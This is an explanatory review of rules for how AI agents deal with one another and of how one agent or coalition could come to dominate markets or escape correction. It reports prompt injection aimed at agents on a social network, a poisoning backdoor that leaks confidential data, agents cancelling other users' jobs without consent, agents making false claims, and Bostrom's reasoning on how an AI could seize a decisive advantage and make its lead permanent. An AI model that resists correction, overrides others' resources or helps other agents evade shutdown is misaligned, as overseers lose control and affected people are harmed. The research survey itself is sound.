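# Rules for interactions between AI agents and safeguards against dominance by one of them

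## Why rules for single AI agents leave out what happens between them

Rules for interactions between AI agents are the standards, contracts, technical protocols and laws that govern how one AI system treats another when each acts for a different person or organisation. Most AI rules so far deal with a single system and its human users. But companies and consumers are giving more tasks to AI systems that work for long stretches without supervision, and these systems interact when they bid in the same auctions, book through the same calendars and edit the same code. In response, researchers have proposed rules for how agents should treat each other, and institutions meant to stop one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, from gaining lasting control over other AIs and people.

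### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, acting through tools and reacting to the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, classifies a system as an agent by whether it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that turns the model's text into actions (such as a web search, a payment or a file edit) and feeds the results back to the model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

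*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a better mobile phone contract. The agent fetches a list from a price-comparison site, picks an offer, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. The phone company might have its own agent, instructed to keep customers on expensive plans. The two agents would then be counterparties serving different principals, and together they would form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents whose actions affect one another. Agents can form such a system without exchanging messages, for example by writing to the same file or reacting to the same posted price.

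Reid and colleagues warn that a company can end up in such a system without noticing if it goes on treating its service agent as wholly under its own control after customers have begun to send agents in their place. In their conversations with industry in mid-2026, they still found few firms that deliberately connected agents to one another, and most customer-facing agents had narrow scripts. Pactum's agents already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people still represent the suppliers. Evidence on bargaining between agents from different companies is therefore thin, and much of it comes from experiments.

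### Safe alone, unsafe together

An ordinary safety test gives one agent many inputs and checks what it does. Passing does not guarantee that two such agents are safe together, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves. The paper calls a system unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set, and calls an agent safe in isolation if it never does so, on any input, when it runs alone. The proof then pairs agents from two families. Each agent is safe in isolation, but a pair is unsafe if its members match and harmless otherwise. With a hundred agents in each family, a hundred of the ten thousand possible pairs would be dangerous, and testing the agents singly would not identify any of them. The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are among real agents.

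Lenders can each meet a fairness standard and still, without choosing to, create a market that treats groups unequally. *Artificial Social Intelligence*, by Tennenholtz and Madmon, reports work by Gradwohl and colleagues on lenders whose automated classifiers all satisfy equal opportunity, a standard criterion that requires creditworthy applicants from different groups to have the same chance of approval. For example, two lenders might each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in group A and half in group B. If the lenders make their mistakes independently in group A, three quarters of its creditworthy applicants get at least one offer. If both lenders turn down the same people in group B, only half of its creditworthy applicants do. In Gradwohl and colleagues' experiments on real and synthetic loan data, the market-wide violations of equal opportunity shrank as the datasets grew,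 but disappeared in only one of four experiments.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five frontier language models as agents in 77 scenarios where several users share something scarce. They chose requests that a current model could handle one at a time. They compared a single coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers wanted jobs done overnight on a computing budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents reached 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator. Without messaging, the teams reached 7%. Many agents never acted, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

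In a second environment, patients' agents competed for slots at a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent case means moving a routine one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 57% of cases and the coordinator in 93%. When one call contained everything, they performed almost equally well. Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, above their coordinator's 84.3%, when they were told not to put urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. This is decent evidence that rules for agents can work, though the remedies were specific to each environment. The comparison with a coordinator is also less realistic for commerce, since two companies negotiating a contract are unlikely to entrust both sides to the same agent.

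Algorithmic trading contributed to a similar accident in financial markets, the flash crash of 2010, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion from US share values. The programs were far simpler than today's agents, but Reid and colleagues expect the same mechanism to affect agents: many respond to one signal in the same way, their combined response moves the market, and that movement becomes the next signal. Official advice has begun to address this risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy several agents to test for behaviour that emerges from their interaction, even where each agent has passed its own evaluation.

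### Three ways to fail, seven reasons why

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of these failures. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by what people want from the system. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, such as in a market.

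Cooperation resolves miscoordination and conflict, but in collusion it is the harm itself, so training agents to be more agreeable to one another is not a safe default. Alignment, in the sense of an agent doing what its principal intends, is not enough either, because two perfectly obedient agents will still conflict if their principals do.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

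- information asymmetries: private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops;
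- commitment and trust: agents cannot make credible promises, so both sides miss gains they could have had;
- emergent agency: harmless parts combine into something with goals or capabilities that none of them had;
- multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weaknesses.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors overlap and that the list may be incomplete. The phone example illustrates some of them. If one company cuts its price and thousands of customers' agents switch to it within the hour, the company may raise the price again. The agents then all leave for the next-cheapest provider, and the cycle repeats across the market. This gets worse when the agents use similar models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, which makes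 a second agent a poor check on the first.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) groups the same problems by scale: drift in meaning between a few agents, coalitions in groups, and cascades across populations. Both schemes are guides to where to look for problems, but neither includes how often they occur.

### What control a company loses at each level

Who can address a failure depends on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, based on the minimum governance shared by any two agents that meet.

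Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It sets the permissions, holds the logs, can test the whole system in a sandbox (a closed test environment) before release, and can switch off any part of it. Such systems still fail, and Reid and colleagues cite a study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between the agents. But the organisation has the access and control it needs to fix these problems.

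Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate or take from a platform. Each organisation still controls its own agents and keeps their design, settings and logs to itself, so no participant can test the combined system alone or use only its own records to work out how an error happened.

Participants also lose the power to undo a mistake. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises during a negotiation of several days that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already be allocating stock, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Shared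 rules can prevent some of this, for instance by requiring a cooling-off period before a transaction clears or by having both agents restate the terms.

Open environments lack even common rules. A company may not know who stands behind a counterparty, or whether the counterparty is an AI agent at all, and no central party can issue identities or order a shutdown. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile. A company can restrict what its agent can do until little can go wrong, but this makes the agent much less useful. Or it can rely on voluntary standards and public registries, which risks infrastructure capture, where agents gain lasting influence over the registries, markets or reputation systems they depend on. Nobody has yet observed such capture at scale.

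The tiers are based on a reading of the literature and talks with firms, and real deployments will fall into more than one. But they show that a company moves down a tier by choosing to connect an agent, however capable the agent is.

### Who has asked for rules, and on what grounds

The idea of rules for how AI agents treat each other goes back at least to the 1990s, when the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for societies of artificial agents. Calls for policymakers and companies to adopt such rules for today's AI agents are much more recent. An early one is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*, a September 2024 summary of a retreat of researchers from industry, universities and non-profits. The participants argued that interactions between AI systems fail in ways that a single system with a human user does not, that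 evaluations rarely covered these interactions, and that governing agents requires identifying them and tracking what they do. They also expected competition to reward whoever cut human oversight first. They asked for identifiers for agents, tools to track behaviour, and tests with several agents at once.

Gabriel and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, began with the need to know who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. They proposed that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user, and they asked developers and policymakers for technical standards that let agents work together, shared incident reports, certification before deployment and perhaps "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents. In the same month, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, compared agents to ships, which carry transponders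 and follow collision rules under the law of the sea. They said the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was the first governance framework to acknowledge multi-agent risks, but only part of the solution.

In a 2025 essay, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described an international security scenario in which two states use agents to attack and defend networks. Each agent learns that aggression works, and the exchange escalates without anyone ordering it. They found no framework that required or even enabled laboratories to test their agents against each other's. They called for neutral sandboxes for such tests, and for behavioural norms amounting to a "social contract" for AI agents.

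These sources are less independent than they look. The Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' report, employs Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, and paid for the SIPRI essay. Gabriel is one of Hammond's co-authors. These ties don't weaken the argument itself, but fewer separate groups arrived at it than the number of publications suggests. Tennenholtz and Madmon, at the Technion, reached a similar conclusion through game theory, which is stronger evidence of independent agreement.

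### General intelligence as a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one AI system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that this ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and illustrates it with the production of a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and delegates parts of it. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the trend analysis in code. The first agent then assembles the result.

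The case for the hypothesis is largely economic. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so buyers turn to cheaper specialists, and shared communication protocols make the specialists easy to combine. If connecting agents stays costly, the network will stay sparse and the risk will shrink. The financial report shows only that agents can combine their skills, which falls well short of general intelligence. The hypothesis also relied on single systems being weak, and most models at the time were limited to software tasks of under three hours. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so a single system may reach general intelligence before a network does.

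The safety argument survives that doubt in part. Tomašev and colleagues observe that most alignment methods assume one system in the hands of one developer, who can test it and hold it back. A network has no such owner, and may have no clear moment of arrival either. As a sign they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve, across many fields, tasks that no member can solve alone. For defence they propose four layers:

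1. market design, meaning the rules, incentives and structural limits of the environment in which agents trade;
2. baseline agent safety;
3. monitoring and oversight;
4. regulatory mechanisms.

No layer needs to be perfect as long as the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons, but that condition is hard to meet. If the monitors run on the same models as the agents they watch, the 60% agreement on wrong answers applies to them too.

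### When one agent can ignore the rules

All of these proposals need someone who can make an agent comply. Dismissal and liability restrain employees but, as Reid and colleagues point out, do not work on an agent, so the pressure has to come from its principal, a platform, other agents or the state. An agent, or a group acting as one, is dominant when it can impose terms on the others and resist correction. A dominant agent can ignore conduct rules, so they protect its counterparties only as long as it follows them.

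The shared-budget experiment showed this on a small scale. The agents had a tool that could cancel or shrink other users' jobs, and only a model's own disposition kept it from using the tool without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Sonnet 5 itself judged what counted as consent. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

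In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The panel placed power centralization among the five most severe of 24 AI risks, and put its chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. These results are expert judgments, and power centralization is a broader category than dominance by an AI.

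Safeguards against dominance also depend on the rules between agents, since weak rules give a dominant group room to form. Agents that collude unnoticed can act as a single agent while appearing independent. Tomašev and colleagues count stable, tightly connected clusters of agents among the signs that a patchwork AGI is taking shape. Such a cluster could come to dictate terms to a whole market, even though none of its members would stand out in a test.

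## How one agent or group comes to dominate the others

Most groups of agents have a hierarchy, and it usually does no harm. In the financial report example, one agent handed out the work, and in the shared-budget experiment, a single coordinator did better than a team of equals. In ordinary delegation like this, a principal gives the coordinator authority for a particular task and can take it back. The agents below the coordinator usually serve the same principal, so no outsider loses when it overrules them.

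A hierarchy becomes harmful when the agent at the top no longer needs anyone's permission to stay there. It imposes terms on weaker agents and, through them, on principals who never accepted its authority. It keeps newcomers out, including ones that would do the job better. It also resists correction, so people who try to limit or replace it either fail or decide the attempt isn't worth it. This resistance matters most, because people can undo unfair terms and reopen closed markets as long as they can correct the agent responsible.

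Size alone does not make an agent dominant in this sense. A booking agent with 90% of a market is not dominant if its customers can quickly switch to another. But the distinction can be unclear, because a company that has built all its processes around one coordinator may find after three years that it can no longer replace the coordinator in practice, even though it is formally free to.

Nobody has yet seen infrastructure capture at scale, so the evidence is about steps that might lead to dominance. Most of it comes from simulations.

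### Stronger agents get better prices

The best evidence of how one agent comes to dominate another comes from bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models haggled over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale, and negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

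Zhu and colleagues measured how much money users lose when a weak agent negotiates for them. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Across 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, weak sellers facing a strong buyer got 9.5% less on average than a strong seller did, and GPT-3.5 got 14.1% less. Weak buyers facing a strong seller paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than a strong buyer did.

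These are percentages of the price, and the effect on profit can be much larger. If a dealer pays 80 for a car that it would normally sell for 100, a price 14.1% lower cuts its profit from 20 to about 6. The choice of seller model also mattered more than the choice of buyer model. Swapping the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while swapping the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In this experiment, a merchant with a cheap agent had more to lose than a consumer with one, although people tend to worry about consumers with cheap agents facing large merchants.

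The exact figures deserve some caution because the average price in the 39 deals was above $1 million, so property dominates the result, and because several of the models were already old in 2025. Good prices also did not guarantee high earnings. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents each had $100 and traded on the company's Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

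For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

Participants did not notice the gap. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. This matters because competition corrects a bad agent only if its users realise they should switch. However, participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus market, 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so every Haiku deal was only simulated. All the participants also worked for the company that makes both models.

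### How a small edge compounds

Negotiating one better price leads to dominance only if the winner can turn that gain into a bigger advantage next time. An agent's owner could spend the money on computing power to run a larger model or do more planning before each offer, and the improved agent would then negotiate even better terms. Reid and colleagues call this a capability–wealth feedback loop.

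This example shows how quickly such a loop could work. Agents A and B start with 50 units each and reinvest everything they earn. A grows by 10% a round and B by 5%. After *n* rounds, A's share of the total is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.10)^*n*). The last column shows what happens without reinvestment, when A gains a fixed 5 units a round and B a fixed 2.5.

| Round | A's holdings | B's holdings | A's share | A's share with fixed gains |
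|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 130 | 81 | 61% | 57% |
| 30 | 872 | 216 | 80% | 62% |
| 50 | 5,870 | 573 | 91% | 63% |

B's holdings more than quadruple in 30 rounds, but B still falls behind whenever the two bid for the same scarce thing, such as computing power. If gains were fixed instead of compounding, A's share would never pass two thirds, so the near-monopoly comes from compounding rather than from A's better results themselves. A newcomer exactly as good as A that enters at round 30 with 50 units will stay at about one seventeenth of A's size, even if A does nothing to keep it out.

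How long the edge lasts matters just as much. If B catches up in skill after ten rounds and both then grow at the same rate, A's share stays at 61% indefinitely.

No experiment has yet tested this whole loop. Zhu and colleagues and Anthropic measured only the first half, in which a better agent wins better terms, and their agents could not spend the gains on becoming more capable. The second half is also limited, because anyone who can pay can buy the best model on sale, and once both sides have it, more money brings no further advantage. The loop should therefore be strongest where the best models are not for sale, or where extra computing power keeps improving the results. There is some evidence for the second condition. Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of one Qwen model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger versions tended to get better deals as buyers and as sellers.

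A small advantage in each deal could add up over many deals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect personal assistants to negotiate more and more frequently, as trading algorithms do, and warn that this could widen the gap between people with good agents and everyone else. Agents can handle the volume, since a single competition mentioned in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) included more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. But nobody has shown that the same agents accumulate the advantages from so many small deals.

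### Reputation and control of shared tools

Reputation can accumulate the way money does. Agents with good reputations attract more business, which brings them more ratings and then more business. Reid and colleagues argue that this could entrench an agent regardless of the quality of its work. A buyer's agent choosing between a supplier with 2,000 good ratings and a newcomer with none has little reason to try the newcomer, which therefore never gets the ratings it needs.

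This argument relies on an analogy with human markets, without measurements of the effect among AI agents. In research cited to support it, language models that passed on experiences of other agents gave too much weight to praise. That would help an established agent whose work has got worse, since complaints would take longer to lower its rating. An agent can also fake a good record by posing as many satisfied customers (a Sybil attack).

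Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of infrastructure capture, in which a purchasing agent searches a public directory for a tool that compares products and picks one that another agent wrote. If the tool favours certain sellers, every buyer that relies on it sends them business, and there is no review board to remove it. Shutting down the agent that wrote the tool would not help, because the tool would stay in the directory. Informal conventions can also outlast the agents that introduced them and seem normal to newcomers.

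Agents already build much of this infrastructure. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents that researchers had asked to interact with agents elsewhere set up a public code repository as a contact point. They added files that other agents could read and revised their conventions when outsiders had trouble with them.

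Neither case amounts to capture. Writing most of the tools gives agents influence only if the tools share a bias or are controlled by the same party, and the 62% figure is not evidence of either. AI Village shows that agents can write rules of contact for strangers, though they did so on a tiny scale and at the researchers' request.

Deliberate attempts to steer other agents have happened outside the laboratory. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow. One actor was responsible for 60 duplicate posts. Such instructions can tell an agent to upvote a post or follow an account, so a successful attack would directly increase an account's reputation. The assessment does not establish how many agents obeyed.

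### One persuasive agent in a group

An agent can also gain control of a group's decisions by changing what the other members believe. Reid and colleagues, citing *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, April 2026), report that a single persuasive adversary cut a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. These figures are very close to those in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

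Amayuelas and colleagues set up debates between three agents, one of which had instructions to defend a wrong answer and win the others over. Each agent answered a question, read the others' answers and could then revise its own. After three rounds, a majority vote decided the group's answer. The experiment used five models and questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40% in most settings, and adding agents or rounds did not remove the effect.

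Some of that loss occurs without persuasion. Suppose three honest agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is then right about 78% of the time. If one of the three instead always votes for the same wrong answer, the other two must both be right to outvote it, which happens only 49% of the time, a loss of 29 points. The loss would be smaller if the honest agents tended to make the same mistakes.

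Comparing the first round with the last, both with the adversary present, better shows the effect of the debate itself. GPT-3.5 groups lost between 20 and 30 points on all four sets of questions. GPT-4o groups lost about 6 points on two sets, gained about 3 and 9 on the others, and moved away from the adversary's answer on all four. GPT-4o, the better model, was much harder to mislead, at least by this kind of adversary.

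Counting all of these changes as persuasion would exaggerate the agents' influence on one another, because agents sometimes change their answers when simply asked to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested this with groups of five GPT-4o agents. On questions where the agents had disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after they reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read one another's full reasoning, so exchanging reasoning with honest agents helped a little.

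Influence can be lopsided even when no agent has bad intentions. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models discuss photographs of plants, and counted how often each cited another's reasoning when it changed its diagnosis. GPT-4.1 changed Qwen-VL's diagnosis 882 times, while the reverse happened 145 times. An agent that rarely changes its own view can also sway others without being right. Grok-4.20 changed Qwen-VL's diagnosis 324 times but revised its own in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate.

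Status may help one agent dominate others. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites experiments in which models complied more with high-status personas and abandoned their own correct reasoning to follow peers that seemed expert. If that carries over to markets, an agent with a strong reputation would persuade others more easily. The paper also cites a finding that a single dissenter with the right answer sharply reduced how often an agent gave in.

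These experiments all used short debates over questions with known answers. An agent that loses such a debate gives up nothing of value and can answer the next question freely, so the experiments are better evidence of how a group goes wrong than of whether one agent could keep control of it.

### Many copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model (a model monoculture) can also act as a bloc without persuading one another or even exchanging messages. Suppose that a thousand companies use purchasing agents built on one model, and that the model is slightly wary of suppliers without a long trading record. Each agent makes a defensible choice, but together they shut every new supplier out of the market. A company that replaces its agent changes almost nothing. It may not even know that the others share its model, since, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can see what a counterparty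 runs on unless the rules require disclosure.

The direct evidence is that different models already tend to make the same mistakes, and copies of one model should do so even more. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) adds some indirect support, since groups in its experiments solved logical puzzles better when their members were stronger reasoners and more diverse. Neither result shows that copies would take over a market.

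There is also evidence that agents can settle into shared behaviour without anyone planning it. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which populations of language models developed common conventions without central direction, along with strong collective biases. In work by Riedl, agents told to consider what the others might do took on stable, separate roles that nobody had assigned.

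But copies of one model can still pursue different goals and compete if their instructions conflict, at least when they trade small items for colleagues. In Anthropic's all-Opus markets, agents haggled on behalf of different people. One asked $75 for a folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65.

A stronger reason for concern is that whoever controls the shared model can influence every copy at once. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a small fraction of the data used to train agents, planting a hidden behaviour that leaked confidential information with a success rate of more than 80% and survived further training. Every agent built on the model would have inherited this behaviour, whichever organisation built it. The dominant party would then be the person or agent that planted the behaviour, acting through the copies.

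### A sudden lead and the singleton

In the extreme case, one agent gets so far ahead that it no longer needs markets, reputation or allies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world government as well as an AI. Whether it is bad depends on its goals and on whether anyone could correct it if those goals turned out to be wrong.

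In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI could help to improve its own successors, with each improvement speeding up the next. A project with a small head start could then pull far ahead of its rivals. It might eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to achieve complete world domination.

The AI would then have to choose whether to use that lead. The United States did not conquer the world between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bostrom argues that human leaders hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. They fear losing what they already have, they are unsure whether the plan would work, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse. An AI whose copies all obey it, and that could always use more resources to advance its goals, would have fewer reasons to hold back. It would also have a reason to make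 its lead permanent, because a rival that catches up could interfere with almost any goal.

Most objections concern the earlier step, in which a small lead becomes a decisive one. Whether this happens depends on how long the lead is compared with the time it takes capability to double. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and everyone improves at the same rate. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19% more capable than its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times. Early accounts of self-improving AI often assumed that capability would double within days or hours.

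Progress may be slower, because training a new model takes months and building the data centres and power supply for it takes longer. Returns also seem to diminish. A model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing power used to train it, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. If that holds for capability in general, the leader slows down first and the others catch up.

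The leader would also have to turn its capability into control before its lead ended. Winning elections or buying up a market takes years, so a lead of a few months would be of little use for either. Sabotaging rivals' computers might take much less time, so whether a short lead is enough depends a lot on how well AI companies protect their systems.

The evidence for diminishing returns makes a sudden takeover seem less likely, but does not rule it out. That evidence comes mostly from research that people directed, and an AI might find faster ways to improve, for instance by rewriting the tools and memory around its model without retraining the model itself. Lower prediction error is also a poor measure of strategic ability, and nobody knows how much a given reduction in error would improve that ability.

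An agent with a modest but lasting edge could also come to dominate gradually, without a single decisive moment, by outgrowing its rivals as A outgrew B. Weaker agents could combine to stop it, but they would have to notice the danger in time, and they would struggle to resist if they relied on the leader's tools or ran on its model.

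## Rules of conduct for agents that deal with other agents

Few agents will ever be able to dominate a market, but any agent that bargains can mislead, pressure or exploit the agent on the other side. Inter-agent ethics is the set of standards for how agents should treat other agents and the people those agents act for. A code that includes only duties to people will differ from one that also includes duties to the agents themselves.

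### Duties to people and duties to agents

Suppose a seller's agent conceals that a used car has been in an accident, and the buyer's agent pays too much for it. If agents owe duties only to people, the seller's agent has wronged the buyer, just as a salesman would if he hid the accident from her in person. This view doesn't require a theory of machine minds, and it makes clear who can complain, who can waive the duty and who should get the money back.

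The rule still needs to protect everyone a deal affects, not only the two principals, because sellers' agents that collude benefit each other's principals while harming buyers.

The case for duties to agents themselves starts from uncertainty about whether they have moral status. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, that it is unsure whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. If agents can suffer, tormenting one would be wrong even if it harmed no person. Companies run so many agents that even a small chance that they can suffer could matter.

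The objections are mostly practical. Nobody knows what would harm an agent that its operator can copy, pause and restart. Claims of harm would also be easy to fake, since a company could have its purchasing agents claim to be distressed whenever a seller refused a discount. More seriously, an agent with a duty to protect other agents would have a reason to keep quiet about their misconduct or to help them escape a shutdown.

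Agents have already shown something like solidarity in Project Deal, Anthropic's market for employees' belongings. One employee let an agent buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent replied enthusiastically that the balls were going to a fellow Claude. Nothing suggests that the seller got a worse deal as a result, but someone selling a car would want an agent that bargained equally hard with every buyer.

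Another argument for treating agents decently doesn't depend on their moral status. Anthropic believes that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often broadly affects the model's understanding of what it is. If so, a model that learns to deceive other agents may become more likely to deceive people. This is a conjecture about training, and learning to deceive agents may not change how a model treats people.

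Current proposals rest almost entirely on duties to people. Gabriel and colleagues' rule that an agent should do nothing illegal for its user mainly protects people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, treats human safety and human rights as paramount. Anthropic comes closer to a duty to agents, because it asks Claude to be courteous to them, but only if they are courteous too, and it allows Claude to treat hostile agents with suspicion. That is closer to business etiquette than to a moral duty, because if agents had moral standing, they would not lose it by being rude.

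### What counts as honest

A buyer's agent with a limit of $100 can offer $60 without revealing the limit. It can also lie and claim that $60 is all its principal can pay. Human professions have different rules about such claims. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but the official commentary ordinarily exempts statements about what a client would settle for. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. A code for agents would have to specify whether such a duty of honesty permits bluffing about price.

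Agents also say false things that nobody told them to say. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. A rule against deliberate lies would not cover this, and a similar false claim about a car's mileage could cost a buyer thousands of dollars. A code should probably require agents to have a source for any factual claim that affects the price.

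Another employee wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. While haggling over the folding bike, it complained of boots worn through from walking. Colleagues would have recognised the joke, but an agent that told a stranger's agent the same story to get a discount would be lying.

A code could go further and require agents to volunteer information. A Harvard Business Review article of September 2026, which Infobae carried in Spanish, described a simulation in which agents looked for business on behalf of companies. The researchers varied four things:

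- how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed;
- how much the agents could decide for themselves;
- whether they could see one another's reputations;
- how rigidly a protocol structured their interaction.

Only disclosure helped consistently. Visible reputations made agents more likely to engage and to propose exploratory meetings. Autonomy helped most when agents had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it. The rigid protocol reduced the number of exchanges that progressed through the early and middle stages.

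The article doesn't report the number of runs or the size of the effects. It also treats progress towards a deal as success, so a protocol that made agents drop bad matches early would look harmful. Disclosure that helps two companies find each other can hurt one of them once they discuss price. A sensible rule would require agents to disclose the facts about what is on offer but let each side keep its price limit private.

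### How hard to push, and whom to obey

Anthropic lets Claude represent only one side in a negotiation, so hard bargaining is acceptable in principle, but it is difficult to distinguish from exploitation. An agent that truthfully mentions a better offer elsewhere is bargaining, because it gives the other agent a reason to improve its offer. Inventing a deadline, or repeating a demand 500 times because the weaker model eventually gives in, provides no such reason and is exploitation.

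Anthropic already rules out some of these tactics, including false urgency and threats, when a business deploys Claude to serve users. But it defines users by their role in the conversation, whether or not they are human. A customer's agent that types into a shop's chat window could therefore count as a user, and so as a principal whose instructions Claude should give weight to. If the shop's Claude contacted the same agent through a tool, the agent would not be a principal, and Claude would owe it little beyond courtesy. Anthropic tells Claude to use judgment when roles are unclear, and expects to give more detailed guidance for such settings.

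Developers largely agree that an agent should not take orders from a counterparty. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not follow instructions from agents that are not its principals, and that it should treat commands inside documents or search results as information. When Claude delegates work to subagents, it acts as their operator or user, and it should also treat their replies as information rather than orders.

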